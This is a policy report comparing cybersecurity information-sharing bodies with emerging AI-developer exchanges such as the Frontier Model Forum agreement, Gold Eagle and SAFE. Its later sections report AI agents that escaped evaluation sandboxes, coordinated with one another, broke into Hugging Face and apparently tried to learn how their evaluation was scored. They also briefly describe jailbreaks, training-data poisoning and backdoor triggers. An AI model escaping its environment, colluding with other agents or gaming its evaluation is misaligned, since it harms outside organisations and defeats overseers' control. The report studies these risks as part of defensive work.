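The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security, provides ransomware warnings, indicators of current attacks, and help after break-ins to states, cities, school districts, police forces and other public bodies. According to Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026), the federal government had supported it since 2005, which allowed it to offer free membership. Members ranged from states with their own security staff to libraries, all on the same terms.

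In 2025 CISA ended a $10 million partnership with the centre, which began charging fees that June. In August, associations of mayors, counties, sheriffs and state technology officials asked Congress to restore the money, without success, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). All federal support stopped on 30 September.

Cybersecurity Dive counted the result eight months later:

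| | When federal funding ended | Eight months later |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 18,574 | 5,618 |
| States and territories | 56 | 23 |
| Local bodies that joined for themselves | Not given | About 2,700 |
| Local bodies whose state paid for them | None listed | 2,895 |

MS-ISAC had lost about 70% of its members. More than half of those that remained were there because a state government had started paying for all its local bodies. Eleven states had agreed to do this by February 2026, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model After Federal Funding* (2026), and fifteen were doing it by the time of the count. Wide membership therefore survived best where state funding replaced federal funding.

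States gave different reasons for leaving. Washington blamed its budget deficit, and when it left, nearly 500 local bodies lost what a state official called "a shared operating picture". Kentucky compared the membership with its own security programmes and decided the membership was not worth the money. Colorado and Michigan also left. Connecticut found the money to stay but did not know whether it could do so again. Many states had already passed their budgets for the year when the fees arrived, so some of those that left may come back.

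Price alone does not explain the losses among local bodies. The lowest fee, for those with budgets below $25 million, rose to $1,495 a year, which is about 0.006% of a $25 million budget but 0.3% of a $500,000 one. John Matelski of the National Association of Counties said larger counties struggle as well, because they have more demands on their money. Some members had probably never used the service much when it was free. Thousands had neither paid nor cancelled, and the centre began removing them, starting with those that used few of its services. The figure of 18,574 therefore overstated how many organisations were active.

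The MS-ISAC collects information automatically from members' systems, including about 400,000 devices with security software and nearly 1,100 sensors that watch for intruders. According to Cybersecurity Dive, these sources shrank only slightly while membership fell by 70%, which suggests that the members who left had supplied little of the data. The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* calls the effect on its intelligence "minimal overall and in some aspects actually positive". The centre has an incentive to reach this conclusion because it is trying to sell memberships, but the sensor counts support it as far as the quantity of data is concerned.

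The harm falls mainly on those that left. They no longer get the alerts or incident help, and they may find it harder to get affordable insurance, because insurers consider ISAC membership. A CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency had "nothing new" planned in the near future to replace the free services. CISA replied that it regularly gives state and local governments threat information and free tools. Those that stayed also lost something, because the centre cut staff. New members now get a self-guided website tour instead of a welcome session with a person, which may save money but weaken the personal acquaintance that practitioners elsewhere considered the basis of trust.

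The centre spent about $1 million a month of its own money on the MS-ISAC in 2025, which over the year came to about as much as the lost partnership had been worth. It still gives free or cheaper membership to 254 of the 1,592 smallest jurisdictions, but its chief executive, John Gilligan, would not say for how long. He called keeping almost half the states a "huge success" in the circumstances. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has drafted a bill that would make the federal government fund the MS-ISAC again.

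Economists would call a small town that only receives warnings a free rider, but its water system and emergency phone lines serve people who have no say in whether it joins. Expelling members who contribute too little would remove the towns that most need help.

### The collaborative that CISA runs

Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, announced the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in August 2021. Agencies and companies were to write joint plans for defending against attacks, using powers Congress had recently granted. Friedman (2021), in *CISA’s new ‘collaborative’ group draws praise from Solarium Commission members*, reports early approval from the leaders of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body that had advised on national cyber strategy. They were not neutral, because they thought the collaborative could help carry out their own recommendations.

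Membership in CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) is voluntary. The agency's *JCDC FAQs* describe it as the government's focal point for cooperation across sectors. They say that participation does not affect a company's chances of winning federal contracts and that policy discussions belong in other councils. Both rules make sense because a government agency controls entry. Without them, companies might join to get close to a customer or lobby a regulator, and would have less reason to share anything useful.

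CISA was less clear about whom it wanted in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). The Record's *CISA advisors urge changes to JCDC's goals, operations, membership criteria* reports that several unnamed participants complained to the press about the collaborative in February 2024. MeriTalk's *Feds CISA’s JCDC Promising but Still in Infantile State* reports that a security official at the Department of Veterans Affairs called it "still in its infancy" that month, two and a half years after its launch, though he and a Treasury official also thought it promising.

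CISA asked its own advisory committee to review the collaborative. The committee's report, *Optimizing CISA’s Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024), won approval at a public meeting that June. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Panel Okays JCDC Improvement Recommendations*, the report recommended a focus on practical joint operations, more clarity about membership, and a "smart rolodex" of partners, which would presumably help CISA find the right expert quickly. The Swiss exchange similarly uses its membership as a directory of vetted people.

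Unclear membership does more harm in a government body than in a club. Members of the ARC know why they belong, because each runs something in a published class of critical systems. Those fighting Conficker knew that each registry was there because it controlled some of the domain names. A company that joined the collaborative could not be as sure why CISA had chosen the other members, or what they would do with a sensitive report. The committee's advice does not prove that this uncertainty made any company withhold information, but a company that doesn't know who will see its reports, or why, has good reason to be careful.

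The collaborative later took up AI, running exercises and producing a playbook. Its dependence on CISA has since become a larger risk than its membership rules. By mid-2026 the Trump administration had cut the agency drastically and reorganised its partnership programmes, and many state and local officials no longer knew how far they could rely on it.

### What the four have in common

| Group | How far members depend on one another | Size | Who pays | Government's part |
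|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Strongly among large banks, weakly across the whole membership | About 7,000 | Members | Encouraged the creation of ISACs |
| ARC | Strongly, since one failure could harm the rest | Small | Members | Identified the critical firms; intelligence agencies work with it |
| Conficker coalition | Completely, for one task | From a few acquaintances to at least 300 people | Volunteers and their employers; ICANN waived fees | Little, apart from funding some research |
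| MS-ISAC | Weakly, since most towns can function if another is hacked | 18,574, then 5,618 | Federal government, then members, states and the operator | Paid, then stopped |
| CISA's collaborative | Varies from member to member | Companies and agencies from many sectors | CISA runs it | Founded it and controls entry |

How much members depend on one another seems to matter more than how alike they are. Banks and power companies worked together in the ARC, and the Conficker coalition won over registries from countries with very different laws. In both, each member could see how another's failure would harm it. The MS-ISAC's members were all public bodies, mostly with similar duties, but a school district loses little when a distant one leaves.

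Size caused trouble, of different kinds, in every case where the records cover it. The Conficker coalition could not make decisions, and FS-ISAC found its platform a burden. The MS-ISAC grew large because an outside funder paid for it, which left it vulnerable when the funder changed its mind. Funding from members is steadier, but groups that rely on it tend to have fewer or richer members. None of these cases is direct evidence that people said less because more people were listening, although the Conficker members' fear of eavesdroppers comes close.

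### Why failures leave fewer records

Successful groups have reasons to describe themselves, since their members want credit, their organisers want recruits, and their sponsors want to justify the money. Nussbaum's article is called *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Success Stories*, and the literature contains few collections of failures. A group that fails usually goes quiet. Its members stop answering email, nobody has a budget for a study, and an honest account might embarrass companies that still work together elsewhere. FireEye's failed attempt against the earlier network is on record partly because the Conficker coalition learned from it. Secret groups of vetted individuals could fail in large numbers without outsiders knowing.

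The two most troubled cases here are visible because public bodies have to explain their spending and a federal advisory committee votes in public. A private exchange that lost 70% of its members would probably not publish the figure, so case histories tend to make private groups look healthier than public ones.

Four cases, even if fairly sampled, could not show what caused each outcome, because they differ in too many ways at once. FS-ISAC has dependent members, plenty of money and a common industry, and any of these might explain its survival. The Conficker coalition had a visible enemy and a deadline, which no permanent body can count on. And nobody can know whether the eight banks would have formed their own group if FS-ISAC had stayed at 700 members.

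The MS-ISAC offers the best chance to learn more, because one thing changed suddenly for thousands of members. Researchers could compare break-ins at towns whose state kept paying with break-ins at similar towns whose state left. Kentucky would make a poor comparison, since it left after judging its own defences good enough. Washington would be better, because it left over a budget deficit and had not necessarily decided that its towns were safe without the service. But a state short of money may also have cut other security spending, and researchers would have to separate the effect of those cuts from the effect of leaving.

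## How AI developers share information now

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to set up their own information-sharing bodies. Chris Meserole told a US House subcommittee that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used advanced AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at every stage of an attack (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A group that one developer shuts out can open an account with another.

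Members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Meserole runs, have shared information under a formal agreement since March 2025. That arrangement is small and private. In the summer of 2026, the US government opened a much larger clearinghouse for software flaws, and an alliance of more than 120 organisations proposed an exchange for AI incidents. The government has also promised an ISAC for AI, but it has not opened yet.

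### The Forum's agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. The founders wanted it to create secure ways to share safety information among companies, governments and others. It began with material that members had already published themselves. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives two examples. After Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, and OpenAI published reports on threats it had seen, the Forum alerted researchers at other companies who worked on the same problems.

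Unpublished information needed firmer rules, so the Forum spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. It announced the resulting agreement on 28 March 2025, and all the member companies signed. Meserole calls it a voluntary side agreement, so signing it seems to be separate from joining the Forum.

The agreement covers three categories of information. The last column of the table is a comparison with the cybersecurity bodies, not part of the agreement.

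| Category | The Forum's examples | Nearest equivalent in ordinary cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, inputs that mislead a model, poisoned training data | An unpatched flaw in software |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their routes of attack, indicators | Indicators and accounts of methods |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to hacking, and to acting without human direction | None |

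Sharing a jailbreak is as risky as sharing an unpatched flaw. Reports about attackers are the most familiar of the three kinds of information, and a sector centre would know how to handle them.

ISACs have no real equivalent of reports about AI capabilities. An AI developer that tells rivals what its new model can do reveals how far its research has got, possibly before the model is on sale, whereas a bank that warns others about a phishing email reveals almost nothing about its own products. Early warning might also matter most for capabilities, because other developers could learn what to test for in their own next model.

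The Frontier Model Forum deliberately kept the scope of its information-sharing narrow. In its May 2026 brief, it argues that focusing on a short list of serious risks brings together the teams who build defences against them and gives those teams what they need. Members are supposed to raise more general AI problems through other channels. The narrow scope is consistent with complaints from users of CISA's automated feed, who struggled to find what was relevant to them.

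### What members may do with a report

A recipient may use shared information only for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. It may use the information to detect attackers, monitor its systems for misuse, strengthen its safeguards, find and fix its own weaknesses, and plan its response to incidents. It may also use it to design tests for its models, do safety research, write internal safety policies, and develop models, for instance by generating synthetic training data that closes a known safety gap.

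The Forum's rule goes further than a colour label, which limits who may see a report but not what they do with it. The closest parallel is the rule at Australia's CI-ISAC against using shared information to gain a competitive advantage, and the Forum's rule will be about as hard to enforce. The training provision is the hardest to police. Suppose a member learns that a rival's model reveals dangerous chemistry information under a certain kind of questioning, and trains its own model to refuse. The new model is safer, which is the purpose of the agreement, but it may also be easier to sell to a cautious customer, and nobody outside the company could separate the safety benefit from the commercial one.

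The Forum says that it built legal and technical systems that keep exchanges confidential, protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its public documents describe these systems only in general terms and don't explain whether a report carries its sender's name, whether the Forum's staff check reports before passing them on, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules. Practitioners in other industries thought these details decided whether people would share anything sensitive. Even a report without a name might not stay anonymous for long, because the Forum has only six members and a description of a model's behaviour could easily identify its maker.

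The agreement's documents mention no minimum contribution either. Six companies can probably notice for themselves if one of them never sends anything.

### What the first year produced

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, states that members had shared information in the categories covered, and mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used the agreement to write guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and to build sets of test questions. In May, the Forum added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

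These claims come from the Forum itself. It has given no count of reports, no breakdown by member or category, and no example of a safeguard that a company changed because of a rival's warning. Outsiders can't tell whether the six companies exchange information every day or only a few files a year. A count alone wouldn't settle much, because the yearly totals that inspectors publish for the federal feed proved a poor measure of willingness to share. A few anonymised cases, with the dates of the warning and the fix, would be more informative and reveal little sensitive information.

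There are reasons to believe that members share something useful. They work on the same problems, are few enough to know one another's safety staff, and could all face regulation if one of their models were successfully attacked. But none of this is evidence that they share anything useful, and a members' association has a strong incentive to call its first year a success.

The Forum plans to widen the scheme. In February it planned to start a pilot with companies outside the Forum, beginning with other frontier AI developers. It also wanted more channels to governments and a way to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. It was still working on the expansion in May, and Meserole's June testimony listed the same six member firms.

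The expansion will test the Forum's design as the first year did not. The six signed after a year of negotiation that included their own lawyers. A newcomer would have to accept rules others wrote, and the six would have to decide how much to tell a company they know less well. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, raise a further difficulty. They can improve the next version but can't recall copies already in use, so a jailbreak report might come too late for them to do much.

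### Rivals who copy models

In April 2026 some members also began to use the Forum against a commercial threat. According to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced on 6 April that they would share information about attempts by Chinese-linked groups to copy their models. FDD is a Washington research institute that favours a hard line on China.

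The copying is done by distillation, or training a weaker "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Developers legitimately distill their own models, but a rival can also distill someone else's model by sending it a very large number of questions and collecting the answers, without breaking into anything. OpenAI and Microsoft accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying from ChatGPT in early 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of distillation in February 2026.

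Information about distillation is easier to share than most of what the agreement covers. The useful facts are which accounts sent suspicious questions, from which internet addresses, and in what pattern. These resemble ordinary indicators, and another developer could search its own records for them. The developer sharing them also has little reason to be embarrassed, since the copier used a service open to paying customers.

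Whether this belongs in a safety agreement is less obvious. Meserole's safety argument is that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the student model openly, criminals can use it without those safeguards. But the three companies also lose business when a cheap copy appears, so they would have good reason to cooperate even if the copies were safe. The April plan is therefore weak evidence that rivals will share information when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

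Safety exchanges can quickly involve sensitive information. A report on distillation, for example, may contain customers' data or hints about prices, and FDD expects antitrust law to make the companies cautious. Meserole asked for official guidance on what companies may share, and said it would be especially valuable for distillation.

### Testing one another's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have also held talks on testing each other's models. They had tried this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings that August. Such testing removes one weakness of voluntary sharing, because the developer no longer chooses which of its model's faults a rival hears about. Two willing companies can do it without a central body.

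Testing a rival's released model is less useful as an early warning, because the public already faces any problems the tester finds, and the test doesn't show what the model did earlier in its maker's laboratory. Testing also requires more trust than a written report if the tester gets access that ordinary customers don't have.

### Gold Eagle

The federal government's new scheme deals with a different problem. AI models have become good at finding flaws in ordinary software, and many of its maintainers can't keep up with the reports. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for such flaws within 30 days. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department.

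A report moves through Gold Eagle in four steps:

1. A participant submits a flaw that an AI tool has found.
2. Gold Eagle's software checks whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already reported it.
3. Selected reports go to VINCE, a website where the finder, the software's maker and professional coordinators can work on a fix in private.
4. Engineers from government and industry decide which fixes are most urgent and help get them to the organisations that need them.

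VINCE belongs to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that only the first part of this process is new, since CISA already used VINCE for its own disclosure programme. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* reports that CISA presents Gold Eagle as a supplement to that programme and to the work of private companies. The last step was unfinished at the launch, when a senior official told reporters that administrators were still creating a way to distribute information about flaws without leaking it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

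Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the government has not said who takes part. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic had promised to join. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that developers of open-source AI models were included but named none of them, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. WaterISAC, the water industry's centre, is one participant that has identified itself. Its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) tells members that it will pass on what matters to them and gives an email address for applying directly. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative drew complaints because companies did not know whom it was for, and Gold Eagle starts with the same uncertainty.

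Experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) had further doubts. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said that the Treasury lacked the relationships with researchers and software makers that CISA and the CERT Coordination Center had built over decades. She also thought the clearinghouse had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports might wait weeks or months. A single database of unpatched flaws would also be an obvious target for hackers.

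Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. Several private schemes already do similar work. The Linux Foundation runs one called Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, and the security company Chainguard runs another called Athena. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, saw value in Gold Eagle even though it might compete with his company. He thought the government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it, but that few finders would report flaws to it first.

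Developers may also have mixed feelings about the government as host. The Record reports that in June the administration forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline over security worries, and relented weeks later. The government asked AI companies to volunteer information roughly a month after showing that it could shut down their products. In those circumstances, developers can fairly safely share flaws in other people's software, but a frank report on their own models would be riskier.

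The legal protection is conditional and may not last. At the launch, the senior official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the 2015 Act, which expires on 11 December. K&L Gates warns that the Act might not cover a flaw submitted through a university's website, because this might not count as sharing with the government. It advises companies to consider a separate federal programme that protects information about critical infrastructure. Researchers who find flaws have even less protection. They rely mainly on a Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and any administration can change it.

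In late October, Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to sort them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. In the same article, Jay Gazlay, who works on software flaws at CISA, said that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored". If he is right, the clearinghouse will be as valuable for the reports it sets aside as for those it passes on. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, since otherwise nobody will know whether the scheme helped.

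### An exchange for failures and near misses

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group led by the chip company NVIDIA, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that more than 120 technology organisations back the plan. In a post the same day, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, explained that SAFE was proposed because organisations usually investigate AI security incidents internally, so others never learn what went wrong.

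Under the draft principles, an organisation would report an incident or near miss in confidence and promptly notify anyone affected. Reviewers would then look at everything that contributed to the failure, including the model, its safeguards, the tools it could use, the people supervising it and the suppliers. They would turn the lessons into guidance that others could apply and check. SAFE might also publish tests and detection rules. The same principles would apply to open and proprietary systems, and no single vendor could control the findings.

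Under the Forum's agreement, members share information about dangers only with one another, while SAFE would collect private reports and publish general lessons for everybody. SAFE would therefore need a trusted go-between, like those in many European exchanges. The six principles that Infosecurity Magazine lists don't cover vetting, so it is unclear how SAFE would keep out someone who wanted to join in order to learn which failures attackers could exploit.

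Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs gave a good reason for a separate exchange. When an AI agent uses access it should never have had, there is often "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". He expected near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tries a forbidden action and fails never makes the news. These reports may also be the hardest to obtain, because a company that had no accident has nothing to explain and would give critics something to quote if it volunteered a near miss.

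SAFE offers no legal protection of its own and would operate within existing laws and contracts. In August it was only a proposal, and its backers had openly asked for help writing the rules.

### The federal plans for an AI centre

CISA had already tried to prepare companies for AI incidents through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which held two exercises in 2024 where officials and companies talked through how they would respond to one. In January 2025, the collaborative published a voluntary playbook based on this work. According to CISA, the playbook explains how partners can share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which legal protections apply, and what the agency will do with a report.

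The playbook is broader than Gold Eagle because it covers failures of AI systems as well as software flaws that AI finds. But it adds no members or money to the collaborative, and its effectiveness depends on the agency behind it, which has been much reduced.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promised a more permanent body, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security would lead its creation, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national cyber director's office. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC to serve a technology instead of an industry. It would circulate warnings about AI threats among all the critical infrastructure sectors.

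The plan has moved slowly. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity and by August its acting director, said that a draft memo was still circulating among agencies and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials were still considering several options, trying to balance government and industry leadership without duplicating what companies had already built. Andersen hoped that the right design would keep the industry from feeling it needed a parallel group later.

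By then the Forum's agreement was almost a year old. SAFE followed in August. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

As of 5 December 2026, there is no sign that the AI-ISAC has opened. CISA's standing within the government may be part of the reason. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency has had no visible part in the White House's new AI task force, and that experts expect the task force to struggle with infrastructure companies as a result. An AI-ISAC would have been a natural place to send the reports of attacks that the task force discussed in November.

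### The four designs side by side

| | Forum agreement | Gold Eagle | SAFE | AI-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Federal agencies, AI developers, software projects and infrastructure operators; no public list | Over 120 organisations back the proposal | Undecided; meant to reach all critical sectors |
| Scope | Flaws in frontier models, threats to them, and their dangerous capabilities | Flaws that AI finds in software | AI security incidents and near misses | Threats to and from AI |
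| Operator | The Forum, an industry non-profit | The Treasury, with CISA and the Department of War | An independent body, still to be formed | Homeland Security to lead its creation |
| Legal protection | The agreement's own terms; the 2015 Act may cover some reports | The 2015 Act, if a submission meets its conditions | None of its own | Undecided |
| Status on 5 December 2026 | In use since March 2025; expansion planned | In use since July 2026 | Proposed in August 2026 | Planned since July 2025; not open |

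### How news of the Hugging Face break-in travelled

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish and download AI models. The evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

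The case is a useful test of the new arrangements because it involved one company inside the Forum and one outside. Other developers running similar evaluations also urgently needed to hear about it so they could check whether their own agents could escape.

Outsiders learned what they know about the incident from publications. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR released its findings to everyone at once in August, weeks after the event. In the first week of that month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had engaged in harmful activity against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without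 safeguards* (November 2026).

It is much harder to tell what developers shared privately. METR was studying how the agents behaved, which helps other developers more than it helps anyone establish who warned whom. The Frontier Model Forum may have warned OpenAI's five fellow members within days, or not at all. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public documents on the scheme, the newest from two months before the break-in. A confidential exchange can't be expected to announce every message, but the break-in was publicly known, and the Forum could say whether it passed on a warning without revealing technical details.

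The incident fits the terms of the Forum's agreement well. Hacking ability and autonomous action are both on its list of capabilities of concern, and members may use what they learn to improve their evaluations and incident plans. However, Hugging Face, which suffered the break-in, is not a member, and the agreement restricts sharing to members. It would have had to hear of the break-in from OpenAI directly or discover it itself.

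OpenAI had the records of what its agents did and the best chance of working out why. Hugging Face could see what had happened on its own systems. A full account needs both kinds of information, as it did with the SharePoint attacks. Even a frank exchange among developers would leave out what affected organizations such as Hugging Face know.

The other channels had gaps too, and the AI-ISAC did not exist. Gold Eagle opened in the same month and could have taken a report of any software flaw involved, but according to a law firm's alert on Mondaq, active incidents should be reported through the existing channels instead. The flaw was also the less important part of the lesson, since fixing it would not stop the next group of agents from looking for another. CISA's playbook covered incidents involving AI systems, and OpenAI could have followed it, but it was voluntary.

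SAFE comes closest to what the case needed. Its draft principles call for timely notice to the affected organisation, confidential analysis, and a review that covers the agents' environment as well as the model. Its backers published them in August, after the break-in. Even if SAFE had been in place, reporting would have been voluntary, and OpenAI would have known that a state attorney general might be interested in the same facts.

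## Whether the cybersecurity models suit AI developers

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early study of how criminals and states might misuse AI, raised the idea of copying the cybersecurity bodies years before AI developers had an exchange of their own. Developers would share some information about new capabilities only with trusted parties, somewhat as ISACs and ISAOs share news of attacks. The study left open which features of those bodies would be useful for AI, and whether every new development should go through a stage of limited sharing or someone should judge each capability separately. It also left open whether the limits should cover code, research papers or even informal notes, and what the risks would be.

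Five years later, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), which draws on a workshop, concluded that organisations still rarely told anyone else about flaws in AI systems or attacks on them. Many security teams lacked the expertise to detect such attacks, and they had no specialised forum for discussing them in confidence. Developers now have the Frontier Model Forum's agreement and several newer schemes, which make it possible to assess more precisely how well designs made for banks and antivirus companies suit AI developers.

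### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Far fewer companies build frontier AI than run banks. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small number of laboratories hold much of the most security-critical knowledge. In such a small group, free riding is easy to notice, anonymity is hard to keep, and one member's departure could remove a large part of the group's knowledge.

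Competitors can share threat information, as members of the Cyber Threat Alliance do. But those members sell products that improve when they pool their data, and they mostly describe attacks on other people. An AI developer that explains why its safeguards failed reveals weaknesses in its own product to companies competing for its customers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, fears a race to the bottom in which developers neglect safety to release the next model sooner. A company in such a race would have little time to write careful reports for its competitors.

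Large banks have a reason to share threat information because they depend on one another. AI developers mostly lack this reason, since a developer may gain customers when a rival's model fails. Some AI companies do depend on one another, beyond the threat of regulation that all the developers share. Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in their data centres, so each pair has a common interest in security, but as supplier and customer. Felstead argues plausibly that working together can itself create dependence, because each company comes to rely on the others' standards, but this can't explain why they would start working together.

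Developers' strongest common interest may be in protecting the text and code they collect from the internet to train their models. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. Any other developer that collected the same repositories might have taken in the same text. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. Nobody is likely to find 250 documents by sampling billions, so a warning that names the repository would be very valuable. The cybersecurity model fits poisoned data well because the recipient can use such a warning like an ordinary indicator,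 searching its data for the repository and deleting the text.

The cybersecurity models fit less well when the information is itself dangerous. An attacker's internet address is useless to other criminals, but they can use a working jailbreak immediately. Even tests meant to make models safer carry this risk. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, notes that evaluators need special methods to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and that anyone who obtained those methods could do the same. Leaked results could also show competitors or criminals which lines of research were worth pursuing. Unpatched software flaws carry a similar risk, but a software maker can usually fix the specific flaw, while an AI developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave many variations open.

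Some of these findings may also be illegal to share. According to *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), export control and nonproliferation laws bar companies from sharing information that could help spread sensitive weapons technology. A developer that shares a finding about its model's knowledge of such weapons risks civil and even criminal penalties, so staying silent is safer. The 2015 Act addresses other legal risks but not this one.

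The comparison with cybersecurity is weakest when the failure comes from an AI model's own behaviour. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests. A firewall can't block the next such case because there is no outside attacker's address to block. Other developers would need to know how the company set up the test, what the model was trying to do, and which restriction failed. Gekker and colleagues suggest extending STIX, TAXII and a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods to cover threats specific to AI. That should help with attacks on models, but a shared test that reproduces the unwanted behaviour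 would probably be more useful for incidents like these.

Finally, safety findings can reveal commercial secrets. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only governments receive details of how a company trains and uses its models. Information about risks, accidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, admit that the line is hard to draw. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions reliably is a safeguard that also improves the product.

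Gekker and colleagues add that AI moves faster than other fields, since a flaw found today may be irrelevant within months. But indicators such as internet addresses go out of date much sooner. A body for AI developers could therefore usually take a day or two to check a report and remove names, which would be too slow for an exchange of internet addresses.

### Proposals for new bodies

Gekker and colleagues interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts in AI, security and government, who then ranked priorities at a workshop. Better sharing of information and incidents came second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The paper recommends an AI-focused ISAC or something similar that would cover attacks, near misses and lessons from operations. It would need clear limits on what members share, several levels of access, membership fees and legal protection for reports made in good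 faith. To prevent free riding, it might require members to report incidents in return for its benefits. The specialists who wrote the recommendation think the Forum is a useful start but see gaps in its membership, security depth and routine exchange of information. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though this recommendation would help those companies less directly than other recommendations in the paper. Most of the hard choices, such as who qualifies for which level of access, remain open.

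Banerjee and Aarne's AI-ISAC would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. It would also include the National Security Agency, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The agencies would share profiles of attackers and warnings of current operations, and the companies would share incident reports and information about new attack methods. Banerjee and Aarne interpret the centre promised in the AI Action Plan as serving the industries that use AI, and they want one for the companies that build it.

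They also want the Department of Homeland Security to create a safe harbour for sharing information about attacks specific to machine learning, such as data poisoning, which existing antitrust protections may not cover. The gap is real, but the department is the wrong body to fill it. Its promise would not bind the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, or private parties, who can also sue under it. Congress created the antitrust exemption in the 2015 Act and would probably have to create any new one.

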